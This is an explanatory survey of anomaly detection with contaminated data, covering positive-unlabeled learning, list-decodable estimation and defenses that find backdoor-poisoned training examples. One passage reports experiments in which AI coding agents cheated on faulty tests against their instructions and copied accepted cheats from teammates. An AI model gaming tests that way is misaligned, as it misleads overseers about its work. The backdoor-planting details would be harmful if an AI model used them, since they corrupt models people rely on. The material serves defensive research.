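A detector that flags cell B leaves 49.5% of the pool and 55% of normal payments unflagged, a ratio of 0.9, which again gives a lower limit of 10% on the share of anomalies. They allow for chance with a margin, as in their test for anomalies. If the margin raises the pool's unflagged share and lowers that of normal payments by one percentage point each, the limit falls to 6.5%. A detector that flags almost everything can come closer to the smallest possible ratio, but it leaves so few normal examples unflagged that chance has a larger effect.

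Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper limit on π holds for every pair of distributions when the data can take infinitely many values, even under irreducibility. As with the test, for any fixed amount of data, anomalies can be too similar to normal examples to detect.

Known frauds give a different kind of limit. If they are representative and all in cell B, frauds can make up at most 50.5% of the pool, because only 50.5% of the pool is in B. Standard methods would use this upper limit as their estimate of π, which is five times the true value. The estimate would be right only if the normal distribution contained no portion of the anomalous one, the reverse of the earlier condition. A bank with representative samples of both classes needs neither condition, because it can solve the mixture equation for π.

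### The cost of a wrong share

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove that not knowing π can greatly raise a learner's error rate. Suppose π is either 10% or 90% and all payments look identical, so the labeled examples and the pool look the same in both cases. The best rule gives every payment the label of the larger class and is wrong 10% of the time, but a learner that guesses the wrong value of π chooses the other label and is wrong 90% of the time.

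In general, without knowledge of π or further assumptions, no method can guarantee an error below the best rule's error times the ratio of the larger class's share to the smaller class's share. This ratio is 9 when π is 10% and 99 when π is 1%. Mansouri and Ben-David also give a method that comes arbitrarily close to this limit with enough data. The result is less alarming for a bank that at least knows fraud is rare, because it can rule out one of the two cases in the example.

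A rough estimate of π can help a lot, depending on which class is labeled. Suppose the bank uses 6% when the truth is 10%. If its labeled examples are honest payments, it puts their share at 94% instead of 90%, and Mansouri and Ben-David's bound allows an error about 1.09 times the best possible, plus a term that shrinks with more data. If its labeled examples are frauds, the same mistake raises the factor to 5. These are worst-case guarantees, so the actual difference may be smaller, but they are a reason to label normal examples when π is uncertain.

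The learner does not need to know π if some rule in the chosen family makes no mistakes. It can choose the rule that accepts every labeled positive and as few pool examples as possible. Reducing the error tenfold then takes roughly ten times as many examples, compared with about a hundred times as many to get ten times closer to the best rule's error when no rule is perfect, even if π is known.

Biased labels further increase the number of labeled payments needed. If the investigator checks honest foreign purchases at a tenth of their normal rate, the bound requires about ten times as many labeled payments. She must still check some of these purchases, because otherwise the labels provide no evidence that they are honest.

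### Deep PU anomaly detection

An ordinary PU classifier trained on known frauds learns the boundary between those frauds and honest payments, so it may classify a new kind of fraud as honest. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues try to avoid this in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data* (2025) by applying the PU formula to an anomaly detector, which models what normal examples have in common.

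One of their two methods, PUSVDD, uses the two losses from the worked example of latent outlier exposure (LOE), which are based on distance from a center. It estimates the loss on normal examples by subtracting π times the known anomalies' average loss from the pool's average loss. If the result is negative, the method uses its absolute value, so lowering the training loss pushes the result back up towards zero. In the earlier example, this would correctly estimate a 10% error for the network that memorized the known frauds.

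In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they treated one kind of object as normal and airplanes as the unseen anomaly, which appeared only in the test. The other eight kinds were seen anomalies. The training data were 4,500 unlabeled normal images, 250 unlabeled seen anomalies and 250 labeled ones. They repeated this with each kind except airplanes as the normal one, and used similar designs for other data sets. The table compares the AUROC of PUSVDD with that of Deep SVDD (the same kind of detector without labels or any correction for contamination), LOE and a PU classifier.

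| Data | Anomalies | Deep SVDD | LOE | PU classifier | PUSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | seen | 0.694 | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.796 |
| CIFAR-10 | unseen | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.683 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | seen | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.700 |
| CIFAR-100 | unseen | 0.552 | 0.528 | 0.452 | 0.573 |
| Retinal scans | seen | 0.702 | 0.750 | 0.565 | 0.822 |
| Retinal scans | unseen | 0.774 | 0.851 | 0.712 | 0.925 |
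| Colorectal tissue | seen | 0.769 | 0.746 | 0.847 | 0.826 |
| Colorectal tissue | unseen | 0.749 | 0.696 | 0.767 | 0.835 |

PUSVDD did best in every row except seen anomalies in colorectal tissue. On CIFAR-100, where pictures of nature were normal and pictures of people were the unseen anomaly, the PU classifier did worse than chance on the unseen anomalies. This fits Takahashi and colleagues' explanation that the classifier's boundary depends on the seen anomalies. But on the retinal scans, the classifier did better on unseen anomalies than on seen ones, so that explanation can't fully account for the results.

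Simple methods that use no labels sometimes found unseen anomalies better than PUSVDD. A plain autoencoder reached 0.665 on CIFAR-100 and 0.965 on the retinal scans, and an isolation forest reached 0.961 on the colorectal tissue. Known anomalies help most with finding more of the same kind, and the choice of underlying detector can matter more than the labels for finding new kinds.

*Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (2025) extends the same approach beyond detection. It applies the PU formula to diffusion models, which generate data such as images, so that they can learn from unlabeled data without learning to produce the sensitive material in it.

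### Tuning and comparing PU methods

Researchers training a PU classifier have to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop, and they often do so using a validation set with labels for both classes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, object that PU learning is meant for cases where no such set is available. They compared 17 algorithms and also tuned them with two measures that need only labeled positives and an unlabeled pool.

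Their proxy accuracy is the fraction of the pool that the classifier classifies as negative, plus twice the class prior times the fraction of labeled positives that it classifies as positive. On average, this equals the true accuracy plus the class prior, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as true accuracy. In the earlier example with known frauds, the proxy accuracy is 0.875 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.035, and the true accuracy is 1.035 − 0.1 = 0.935.

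The other measure, proxy AUROC, treats the whole pool as negative and doesn't need the class prior. It also preserves the order of classifiers on average, but it can make the differences between them very small. Suppose the pool is a fresh random sample with π at 10%, and two detectors have AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.8. With known frauds as the labeled class, their proxy scores are 0.86 and 0.77. With honest payments as the labeled class, the scores are 0.54 and 0.53, because nine in ten comparisons are between two honest payments. A bank would need a large validation set to measure that difference reliably.

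Bekker and Davis describe another measure that doesn't need π. It squares the fraction of known positives that a detector catches, then divides by the fraction of all examples the detector flags. The result is high only when the detector catches many positives with few false alarms. Like the proxies, this measure relies on SCAR. If customers report only obvious frauds, all of these measures will give higher scores to detectors that find obvious frauds.

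Wang and colleagues' results depended considerably on the measure they used for tuning. In one task based on CIFAR-10, the Holistic-PU algorithm reached 81.8% accuracy when they tuned it with true labels, but only 50.2% with proxy accuracy, about the same as guessing. Another algorithm, VPU, had an AUROC of 0.929 but an accuracy of only 65.7% when they tuned it with proxy AUROC, which evaluates the ranking and ignores the threshold. Most of the other algorithms lost much less. No algorithm was best on every data set and measure, and some early, simple methods did well.

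Wang and colleagues also found that many comparisons put some algorithms at a disadvantage. Formulas like the one from Kiryo and colleagues assume that the pool is a separate random sample. But benchmarks are often built from a single data set by labeling some of its positives and removing them from the pool, which changes the pool's composition. If 10% of the payments in a bank's log are fraudulent and an investigator removes half of the honest ones after checking them, 18% of the remaining payments are fraudulent.

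The remedy is to put the labeled examples back into the pool when calculating its average loss. In the same CIFAR-10 task, with tuning by proxy accuracy, this raised the accuracy of the uncorrected PU method from 80.2% to 85.9% and that of Kiryo and colleagues' version from 82.0% to 85.5%. Without the remedy, accuracy fell as the number of labels grew, because each additional label took another positive out of the pool.

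Takahashi and colleagues' experiments contain a similar mismatch. They set π to 10%, the anomaly share of the whole training set, but the pool excludes the labeled anomalies, so only about 5% of it is anomalous. When they varied π, their detector still did best at around 10% on most data sets, so the mismatch may have done little harm there.

A recent method reduces the need for tuning by training one model in advance for many PU problems. In *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on artificial data sets whose hidden labels they knew. The model, PUICL, takes the labeled positives and the pool of a new data set together as input and returns the probability that each pool example is positive, without further training. Each prediction can use the whole pool, whose overall composition carries information about which examples are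 positive.

On 20 tasks made from real tables, PUICL had an average AUROC of 0.882. The best of four other methods reached 0.841 by estimating the ratio between two densities, much like the comparison in the previous section. The labeled positives came from the larger class, as they would if a bank labeled honest payments, but the other class made up about half of each pool.

This makes the results hard to apply to rare anomalies. During training, the share of the unlabeled class never fell below 10%, and Liu and colleagues don't guarantee performance outside the training range. The artificial data also followed SCAR and had at most 20 features. PUICL doesn't report an estimate of π, so a bank that needs one would have to get it another way.

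## When most of the pool may be bad

Robust estimation needs most examples to be normal, and comparing a pool with a reference sample needs that sample to be large and clean, and the draws to be independent. A separate body of theory covers pools where most examples may be bad, someone may have chosen the bad ones deliberately, and the investigator has checked only a handful.

### How cheating can become the majority

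In AI training data, a bad majority can build up quickly. Vaid's experiments with coding agents, including the 256-agent networks described earlier, used problems from ImpossibleBench. Each problem has a faulty test that every correct solution fails. Agents had instructions to report such problems and not to work around the tests. Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

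The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings, so a developer who tested the model alone would badly underestimate π for the team's output. Catching the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The effect depends on the model. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and real training data would contain far fewer faulty tests. But where a test is faulty, honest solutions fail it, so the usual quality filter, which keeps only passing solutions, keeps almost nothing but cheats. Vaid leaves open what training on them would do, but the Countdown-Code model learned to cheat from a far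 smaller share of cheats.

### Why a majority rule fails

Suppose half the values in a pool cluster around 0 and half around 10, with the same spread, and one cluster is normal while the other is fake. The pool looks the same whichever cluster is normal, so any method gives the same estimate of the normal mean in both cases. That estimate must be wrong by at least 5 in one of them. More data doesn't help, and a fake cluster farther away makes the error larger. This is why no estimate can have a breakdown point above 50%.

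Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) give this symmetry argument in *Learning from Untrusted Data* and suggest that such symmetries may be the only real obstacle. Nobody can tell which cluster is normal, but the normal value is clearly about 0 or about 10, and one checked example with the value 0.3 would settle which.

They study two kinds of learning based on this idea. In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, a method returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be nearly right. In semi-verified learning, the method also has a small set of trusted, or "verified", examples, which it can use to choose one answer from the list.

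### What the adversary can do

Both models assume that a fraction 1 − π of the pool consists of independent draws from the normal distribution P0, and that the user knows roughly how small this fraction could be. They assume nothing about the rest, so an adversary can choose the bad examples after seeing all the good ones, and the bad examples don't have to be independent or come from a single distribution P1. The guarantees therefore still hold if agents copy cheats from each other.

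In the basic model, the adversary cannot alter or remove good examples. If it could overwrite them, Charikar and colleagues' error bound would grow by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − π).

The symmetry arises because the adversary can add examples. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) studies an adversary who can only remove examples, with a probability that depends on their values but stays below a fixed limit. With enough data, one can then estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known covariance as accurately as desired, even if the limit is above one half. This requires no verified examples, because an adversary who can only remove data can't build a fake cluster at 10. A bank's filter that blocks some honest payments does this milder kind of damage, but fraud and tampering add examples.

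### The guarantee for estimating a mean

Suppose each example consists of d numbers, and normal examples have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. If the pool has at least d/(1 − π) examples, Charikar and colleagues can produce a list of roughly 1/(1 − π) candidate means. With high probability, the best candidate's distance from the true mean is at most

C · σ · √(log(2/(1 − π)) / (1 − π)),

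where C is a constant that they don't specify. Without C, the bound is about 5.5σ when 10% of the pool is good and 23σ when 1% is. These are large errors for a single variable, but they don't grow with d. In a neural network layer with 4,000 values, a typical normal example can itself be √4000 · σ, or about 63σ, from the mean. If at least 51% of the pool is good, one candidate is enough.

The list stays short because each candidate needs support from a large part of the pool. Charikar and colleagues illustrate this with a simple but extremely slow procedure. A set of examples is stable if it makes up at least a fraction 1 − π of the pool and its mean barely changes when you keep only a modest part of it. A large sample from a well-behaved distribution has this property, so the good examples form a stable set.

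1. Find a stable set that overlaps very little with the sets already on the list, and add it.
2. Repeat until there are no more such sets.
3. Return the mean of each set on the list.

At most 2/(1 − π) sets of this size can fit in the pool with so little overlap. When the search ends, the good examples must overlap substantially with some set on the list, because otherwise the procedure would have added them. The mean of the shared examples is close to both the mean of the good examples and the mean of that set, so those two means are close to each other.

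An adversary can put bad examples near the good ones, shifting the estimate only slightly, or put them far away, adding wrong candidates to the list. If 25% of the pool is good, the adversary can build three fake clusters, each as large as the good one, so the list needs four candidates.

The efficient version of the method gives each example its own estimate of the mean and requires all these estimates to lie within a small ellipse. It then reduces the weight of the examples that stretch the ellipse most.

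### Choosing with a few verified examples

The number of verified examples needed to choose among m candidates grows only with the logarithm of m. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to choose. For each pair of candidates that are far enough apart, the method projects the verified examples onto the line through both and checks which candidate the average is closer to. It returns any candidate that wins all its comparisons.

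This is why the verified set can be smaller than the number of dimensions. Suppose there are 4,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of σ in each, and the investigator has 20 verified examples. Their average is typically about 14σ from the true mean, because small errors in 4,000 directions add up. That is far too inaccurate to estimate the mean, but 20 examples are more than enough to choose between two candidate means from the pool that are 10σ apart, one of them correct. Only the error along the line between the candidates affects the choice, and its standard deviation is σ/√20, or about 0.22σ. She would choose the wrong candidate only if this error exceeded 5σ.

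Even a small verified set can take many checks to collect when good examples are rare. As *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) points out, finding k good examples by checking random ones takes about k/(1 − π) checks. In a pool that is 99% bad, finding 20 good examples takes about 2,000 checks.

In some cases the pool adds almost nothing to the verified set. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study data in which each example has its own known probability of being corrupt, with semi-verified learning as a special case. If the only assumption about normal examples is that they lie within a distance r of some center, the best possible squared error is, up to a constant factor, r² times the smallest value of

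1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of examples whose probability of being corrupt is at most t. If each example in the pool has a 60% chance of being corrupt, this is at least 0.36 for any method that uses the pool, but only 0.05 for 20 verified examples alone. The pool was more useful in the 4,000-dimensional example because normal examples varied in many directions but only a little in each.

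### Smaller good fractions and more accurate answers

Learning can succeed with a very small fraction of good sources if each source provides several pieces of information. In *A Data Prism* (2017), Meister and Valiant consider many evaluators who each give yes-or-no ratings to r random items. A fraction 1 − π of the evaluators are reliable, and the learner knows the true values of a few random items. If reliable evaluators make no mistakes, the learner can recover nearly all the values whenever 1 − π is above 1/2^r. With ten ratings each, one reliable evaluator in 1,000 is enough. If reliable evaluators get each item wrong with probability p, the threshold is 1/(2 − 2p)^r, or about one in 357 for ten ratings and a 10% error rate.

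The method considers every group of r items separately. Each group has 2^r possible combinations of ratings, so the average combination has a share of 1/2^r. When reliable evaluators make no mistakes, they all give the correct combination, so its share is above average. The learner can rule out every combination whose share is average or lower, and there is always at least one because they can't all be above average. Across all the groups, this leaves a limited number of substantially different answers, and the verified values are enough to choose among them. At the threshold, unreliable evaluators could make all combinations equally common, so the ratings would contain no information.

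In earlier work, with about as many evaluators as items, each evaluator had to give a number of ratings that grew with the cube of 1/(1 − π). In Meister and Valiant's method, that number grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − π), but the method needs roughly n^r evaluators for n items and r ratings each. For 1,000 items and ten ratings each, that is 10^30 evaluators.

Chen and colleagues improved the accuracy of the list instead. They consider a normal distribution with the same known standard deviation σ in every direction. Earlier efficient methods had errors of at least about σ√log(1/(1 − π)), even with a very large pool. Those methods find a set guaranteed to contain only about a fraction 1 − π of the good examples. If 10% of the pool is good, these could be the most extreme tenth of the good examples in some direction, and their mean would be about 1.75σ from the true mean.

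Chen and colleagues show that a longer list can reduce the error to any chosen level εσ. The list needs about exp(log²(1/(1 − π))/ε²) candidates, up to a constant in the exponent, and they prove that no method can do better in general. Neither the length of the list nor the number of verified examples needed to choose a candidate from it depends on the number of dimensions. With 10% good examples, ε = 0.5 and all unspecified constants set to 1, the list would have about 1.6 billion candidates, but about 85 verified examples would be enough to choose one. In 4,000 dimensions, estimating the mean equally well without the pool would take about 16,000 verified examples.

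This result is far from practical because the required pool size grows exponentially with the length of the list. It also depends on knowing the covariance of the normal examples. Charikar and colleagues prove a limit for cases where only an upper bound on the covariance is known. With 4,000 dimensions and 10% good examples, no method that has fewer than about 1,200 verified examples can reliably get the error below about 0.3σ.

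### From a good estimate to labels

All these guarantees require the verified examples to come from the distribution that the investigator wants to learn. In the pool with clusters at 0 and 10, suppose the cluster at 0 is the normal one, but she can verify only unusual normal examples with values around 6. These are closer to 10, so she chooses the fake cluster. Checking more examples of the same kind would make her more confident in the wrong answer. Trusted sets for AI systems are often narrower than the pool, because people can verify only the easier examples.

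A good estimate of the mean also doesn't show which examples are bad. Suppose half the pool is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversary chooses the other half to have mean 1 and the same spread. The pool's average is 0.5, only half a standard deviation from the true mean. But even someone who knew both distributions exactly would mislabel about 31% of the examples.

Charikar and colleagues prove that if the pool contains several well-behaved groups, their method assigns nearly every example in a group to a candidate close to that group's mean. However, it may also assign any number of bad examples to the same candidate. They note that an adversary can place a fake cluster so close to a real one that a method must either merge the two or risk splitting the real one.

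Meister and Valiant's method recovers nearly all the values, but the few it gets wrong may be the ones that matter. They give an example in which the ratings show only that no group of r items is entirely false. Up to r − 1 items could then be false, and finding them would require checking a large share of the items. With 1,000 items and r = 10, a learner who called every item true would be right about at least 99.1% of them but could miss nine false items, which might be all the anomalies.

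## Finding deliberately poisoned training examples

In the theory of bad majorities, an adversary can add any examples. Most real attackers only want the model to learn a particular behavior. The examples used to teach it tend to leave traces in the trained model that a defender can look for.

The most studied goal of poisoning is a backdoor, which changes a model's behavior whenever a planted pattern, called the trigger, appears in an input. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) demonstrated this in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* using CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images of each of ten kinds of object. They added a small mark to 250 images of one kind, such as planes, and put them in the training set labeled as another kind, such as birds. In eight such tests, the network mislabeled between 74%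 and 99.8% of new images with the mark. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92 to 93%, the same as with clean training data.

The defender has the training data and can train models on it, but doesn't know the trigger or its target label. She must find the planted examples, delete them and retrain from scratch. She can miss some, as long as too few remain for the model to learn the backdoor.

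### Directions of excess variance

Tran and colleagues treat the examples with one label as a contaminated reference set, in which the real birds are normal and the marked planes are anomalies. Their method needs no clean data:

1. Train a network on all the data, including the poisoned examples.
2. For each example with a given label, record the activations of one of the later layers, which form a long list of numbers. Subtract the average list.
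3. Find the direction in which the lists vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and retrain.

The method uses the same effect that hid the anomalies in the first example of masking. If a fraction π of the examples are anomalies and their mean is a distance Δ from the mean of the rest, the separation adds π(1 − π)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two means. When there are thousands of directions to compare, this extra variance can make that direction stand out and reveal the anomalies.

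Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the groups are far enough apart. Suppose neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction, and the distance between their means is at least

σ√(6/π).

Some threshold on the score then misclassifies less than a fraction π of each group. The required distance is about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned and 35σ when 0.5% are, so rarer poison has to be more extreme to be detected. Raw pixels did not separate the groups well enough, but the activations did, probably because the mark predicts the label so well that training amplifies it.

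In the main experiments, which used 250 or 500 poisoned images, the method removed all of them in nine of 16 tests. In the worst case it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was at most 0.8 percentage points higher than on a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to make the normal examples less alike.

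The method also discards clean data. The defender has to set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every label, because she doesn't know which label the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each label, or 3,750 of the 50,000 in total.

### Estimating the clean data first

The direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose the activations of clean images have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps because backgrounds differ, and 1 in another. If 5% of the images are poisoned and lie 6 units away in the second direction, the variance there rises from 1 to 2.71. The first direction still has a variance of 100, so the method uses that direction and misses the poisoned images.

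*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by measuring variance relative to the variance of clean data. It first estimates the mean and covariance of the clean activations with a robust method that limits the influence of the poisoned ones. It then whitens all the activations, rescaling them so that clean data would have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the two variances become 1 and 2.71, so the poisoned direction stands out.

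SPECTRE needs the robust estimate because whitening with the ordinary covariance of all the data would give both directions a variance of 1, which erases the signal. In a test with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 124 with the robust estimate and only 51 with the ordinary one.

A robust estimate needs more examples than the square of the number of dimensions, and the network had 4,096 activations but only 5,000 images per label. SPECTRE therefore reduces the activations to at most about a hundred directions. Too few directions may leave out the one that separates the poison, and too many make the estimate unreliable, so the method tries different numbers and keeps the number that gives the highest average anomaly score. This score, called a quantum entropy score, combines the directions, giving more weight to those with more excess variance. SPECTRE also uses the average score to identify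 the target label, and did so correctly in every attack whose trigger worked more than a third of the time.

The table shows how often a one-pixel trigger worked before and after each defense.

| Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older method made things worse because it removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones. SPECTRE initially had little theoretical support, since the guarantee for its robust estimate holds only for normally distributed data and far larger samples. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved, in a simplified setting, that a second model trained only on data that passes SPECTRE's filter doesn't learn the backdoor.

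### What later tests found

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest as complete defenses. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested them on seven attacks on CIFAR-10. On average, spectral signatures found 51.9% of the poisoned images and SPECTRE found 68.2%. However, spectral signatures found less than 1% in three of the attacks, and SPECTRE found at most 1% in two.

The hardest attack used only 25 poisoned images out of 50,000, all with labels that look correct to a person, and neither method found any of them. Spectral signatures also left 7,963 of the 25,000 poisoned images in the data when half of the training set was poisoned with a simple trigger.

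Both methods examine the examples under one label at a time, but most of the text used to train language models has no labels. Pan and colleagues' closest test to this situation used networks that learn from unlabeled images. They ran both methods on all the images together, and neither found more than 3% of the poisoned images in any of three attacks.

Models that write code have the same vulnerability, and researchers are still trying to improve spectral signatures for them. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack configuration succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The poisoned models could also look good enough in ordinary use for developers to prefer them.

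### Opposite training on a clean set and a pool

Pan and colleagues' own method, ASSET, assumes that the defender also has a small base set of clean examples from the same distribution as the clean part of the pool. The base set needs no labels. It had 1,000 images in their experiments.

ASSET trains a network to have a low loss on the base set and a high loss on the pool. If L₀ is the average loss on clean examples and L₁ the average loss on poisoned ones, the quantity to minimize is

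L₀ − [(1 − π)L₀ + πL₁] = π(L₀ − L₁).

The pushes on clean examples nearly cancel, and the net effect is to lower the loss on clean examples and raise it on poisoned ones. An example with a high loss after training is therefore suspicious. For unlabeled data, the loss is the variance of the network's outputs across the possible classes, so the outputs become similar across classes for clean examples and uneven for poisoned ones.

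This is another way to compare a reference sample with a pool, and it has the same weakness. Because of the factor π, rare poison has little effect on training. A large network can also memorize which set each example belongs to, and then it gives a high loss to the clean examples in the pool as well.

Pan and colleagues deal with both problems by adding an inner step. For each small batch from the pool, they train a simple classifier to tell the batch from base examples, and use it to pick the most suspicious examples in the batch. ASSET then raises the loss only on those, so it mostly raises the loss on real poison. To set the final threshold, it discards the half of the pool with the highest losses, fits a normal distribution to the remaining losses, and flags every example whose loss is extremely unlikely under that distribution. This requires at least half of the pool to be clean.

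ASSET found 95.8% of the poisoned images on average across the seven attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. The best earlier method found 83.5%, but none of the poisoned images in the hardest attack, where ASSET found 23 of 25. ASSET also flagged about 170 clean images in that attack, so roughly seven in eight alarms were false. This would be a problem for an investigator trying to identify which images someone had planted, but it hardly matters for cleaning a training set, since 170 images are easy to spare. The trigger's success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.7%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

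The amount of poison made little difference to ASSET's performance. In tests with two simple triggers and between 25 and 25,000 poisoned images, it left at most 17 of them in the data. It also found 95.0% of the poison on average in unlabeled training data and 97.2% in data for adapting an existing network to a new task. Like all these methods, it is weaker against a poisoner who knows how it works.

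### How pure the clean set must be

In those experiments, the base set came from CIFAR-10's official test images, which were unpoisoned. A developer who collects all her data from the internet has no such source. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how a few poisoned examples in the base set affect five other defenses.

| Defense | Measure | Clean base set | Contaminated base set | Bad examples |
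|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | poisoned examples found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 in 100 |
| MNTD | AUROC for spotting backdoored models | 0.999 | 0.628 | 10 in 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | trigger success after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 in 1,000 |
| I-BAU | trigger success after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 in 1,000 |
| MW-Net | accuracy despite wrong labels | 91.2% | 81.8% | 20 in 100 |

One poisoned image made the first detector almost useless. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU try to remove a trigger's effect from a trained model. Without either defense, the trigger worked 97.4% of the time. With eight bad examples in a thousand, I-BAU removed little of the backdoor. MW-Net, which handles accidental or deliberate mislabeling, tolerated bad examples much better.

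Choosing the base set at random from the pool is therefore risky. If 1% of the pool is poisoned, 100 random examples are all clean only 37% of the time. If 5% is poisoned, the chance is below 1%.

Checking the examples by hand often fails when the poisoning changes only the image. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labeling companies and gave each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned in one of 16 ways. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when only the label was wrong, about 11% when both the image and the label had changed, and more than 86% when only the image had changed. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

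In that last case, about 9.5% of the images that passed inspection would still be poisoned, so inspection would achieve almost nothing. Even in the second case, about 1.3% of the accepted images would be poisoned, more than the share that disabled I-BAU. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people might do better with larger ones.

Automatic outlier detectors did no better when Zeng and colleagues used them to pick the least suspicious images. In one attack, 90% of randomly selected images were clean, but every image that one detector picked for the target label was poisoned. The poisoned images evidently looked more typical of that label than the clean ones did.

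Meta-Sift looks for a way to split the pool so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. A model that has seen only clean images predicts mislabeled or altered ones poorly, so the worst results should come from a split between clean and poisoned examples. But a model trained only on poisoned examples also does badly on clean ones, so the split alone can't show which part is clean. Meta-Sift therefore also relies on the majority assumption and treats the larger part as clean.

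Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be in the clean part. A small network computes the weights from the examples' losses. Training alternates between fitting a model to the weighted examples and adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the rest. Zeng and colleagues repeat this with several random starts, combine the weights, and keep the highest-weighted examples of each label.

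Choosing a clean base set is easier than finding all the poisoned examples, because less than 1% of the pool can be enough. Meta-Sift can therefore leave out every doubtful example without losing anything important. Across a wide range of attacks, the sets it chose contained no poisoned examples, and defenses worked at least as well with them as with clean examples chosen at random. The defense results are encouraging because the least doubtful examples could easily have been too narrow a set to represent the rest.

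### Planted patterns and natural ones

All of these methods assume something about how planted examples differ from natural ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show that without such an assumption, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

Suppose 250 of the 5,000 training images labeled "deer" show a yellow tag on the animal's ear. These images may come from a deer farm, where the animals wear tags, or an attacker may have pasted the tags on so that the model will label anything with a yellow tag a deer. If the pasting is good enough, the two training sets are identical, and so are the models trained on them. A detector that uses only the data and the model must produce the same result in both cases, so it either throws out real farm deer or misses the attack.

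This is the same kind of argument as the one about two equal clusters at 0 and 10. The replies all add information or an assumption:

- Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and they build a detector with a guarantee under that condition. An attack that works with few examples probably needs a strong feature. But a natural feature can be strong too, and the detector would then flag it.
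- Tran and colleagues assume a large gap between the average activations of clean and poisoned examples. Farm deer could produce such a gap as well.
- Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained on the clean examples predicts the poisoned ones badly. This is plausible when the labels are wrong, but less obviously so when they are right.
- ASSET assumes a clean base set from the same distribution. This doesn't restrict the attack much, but it requires the defender to know where the base set came from.

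The last reply seems the most convincing to me in principle, because it brings in evidence about the history of the data.

If the tags are natural, they should be as common in clean images as in the pool. The 250 tagged deer make up 0.5% of the 50,000 images, so a clean base set of 1,000 random images would contain about five. The chance of it containing none would be below 1%. Finding no tags in the base set is therefore good evidence that someone planted the ones in the pool.

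The evidence is much weaker for rare patterns. If only 25 images had tags, a clean sample of 1,000 would contain no tagged images about 61% of the time, even if the tags occurred naturally. ASSET found 23 of 25 planted images with a base set of 1,000 images, so it must have relied on more than a difference in frequency. Presumably the planted images differed from everything in the base set, but a small group of real, unusual images might differ just as much.

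Pan and colleagues give a more optimistic argument. For two distributions, the lowest average error rate that any detector can achieve is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. They hold that poisoned examples never occur naturally, so TV is 1 and a perfect detector exists. In the three-cell example of payments, TV is 0.55, and the best detector has an average error rate of 22.5%. The argument doesn't show that the defender can find the perfect detector, and it assumes that cases like the farm deer don't occur.

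A developer might also reply that the origin of the tags doesn't matter, because a model that classifies a truck with a yellow tag as a deer is faulty either way. But ignoring their origin changes the task from finding planted examples to deciding which features a model should use.

### Checking new inputs against trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* scores new inputs instead of training examples. It checks whether the model handles an input the same way it handles trusted ones, and needs only the finished model and a trusted set.

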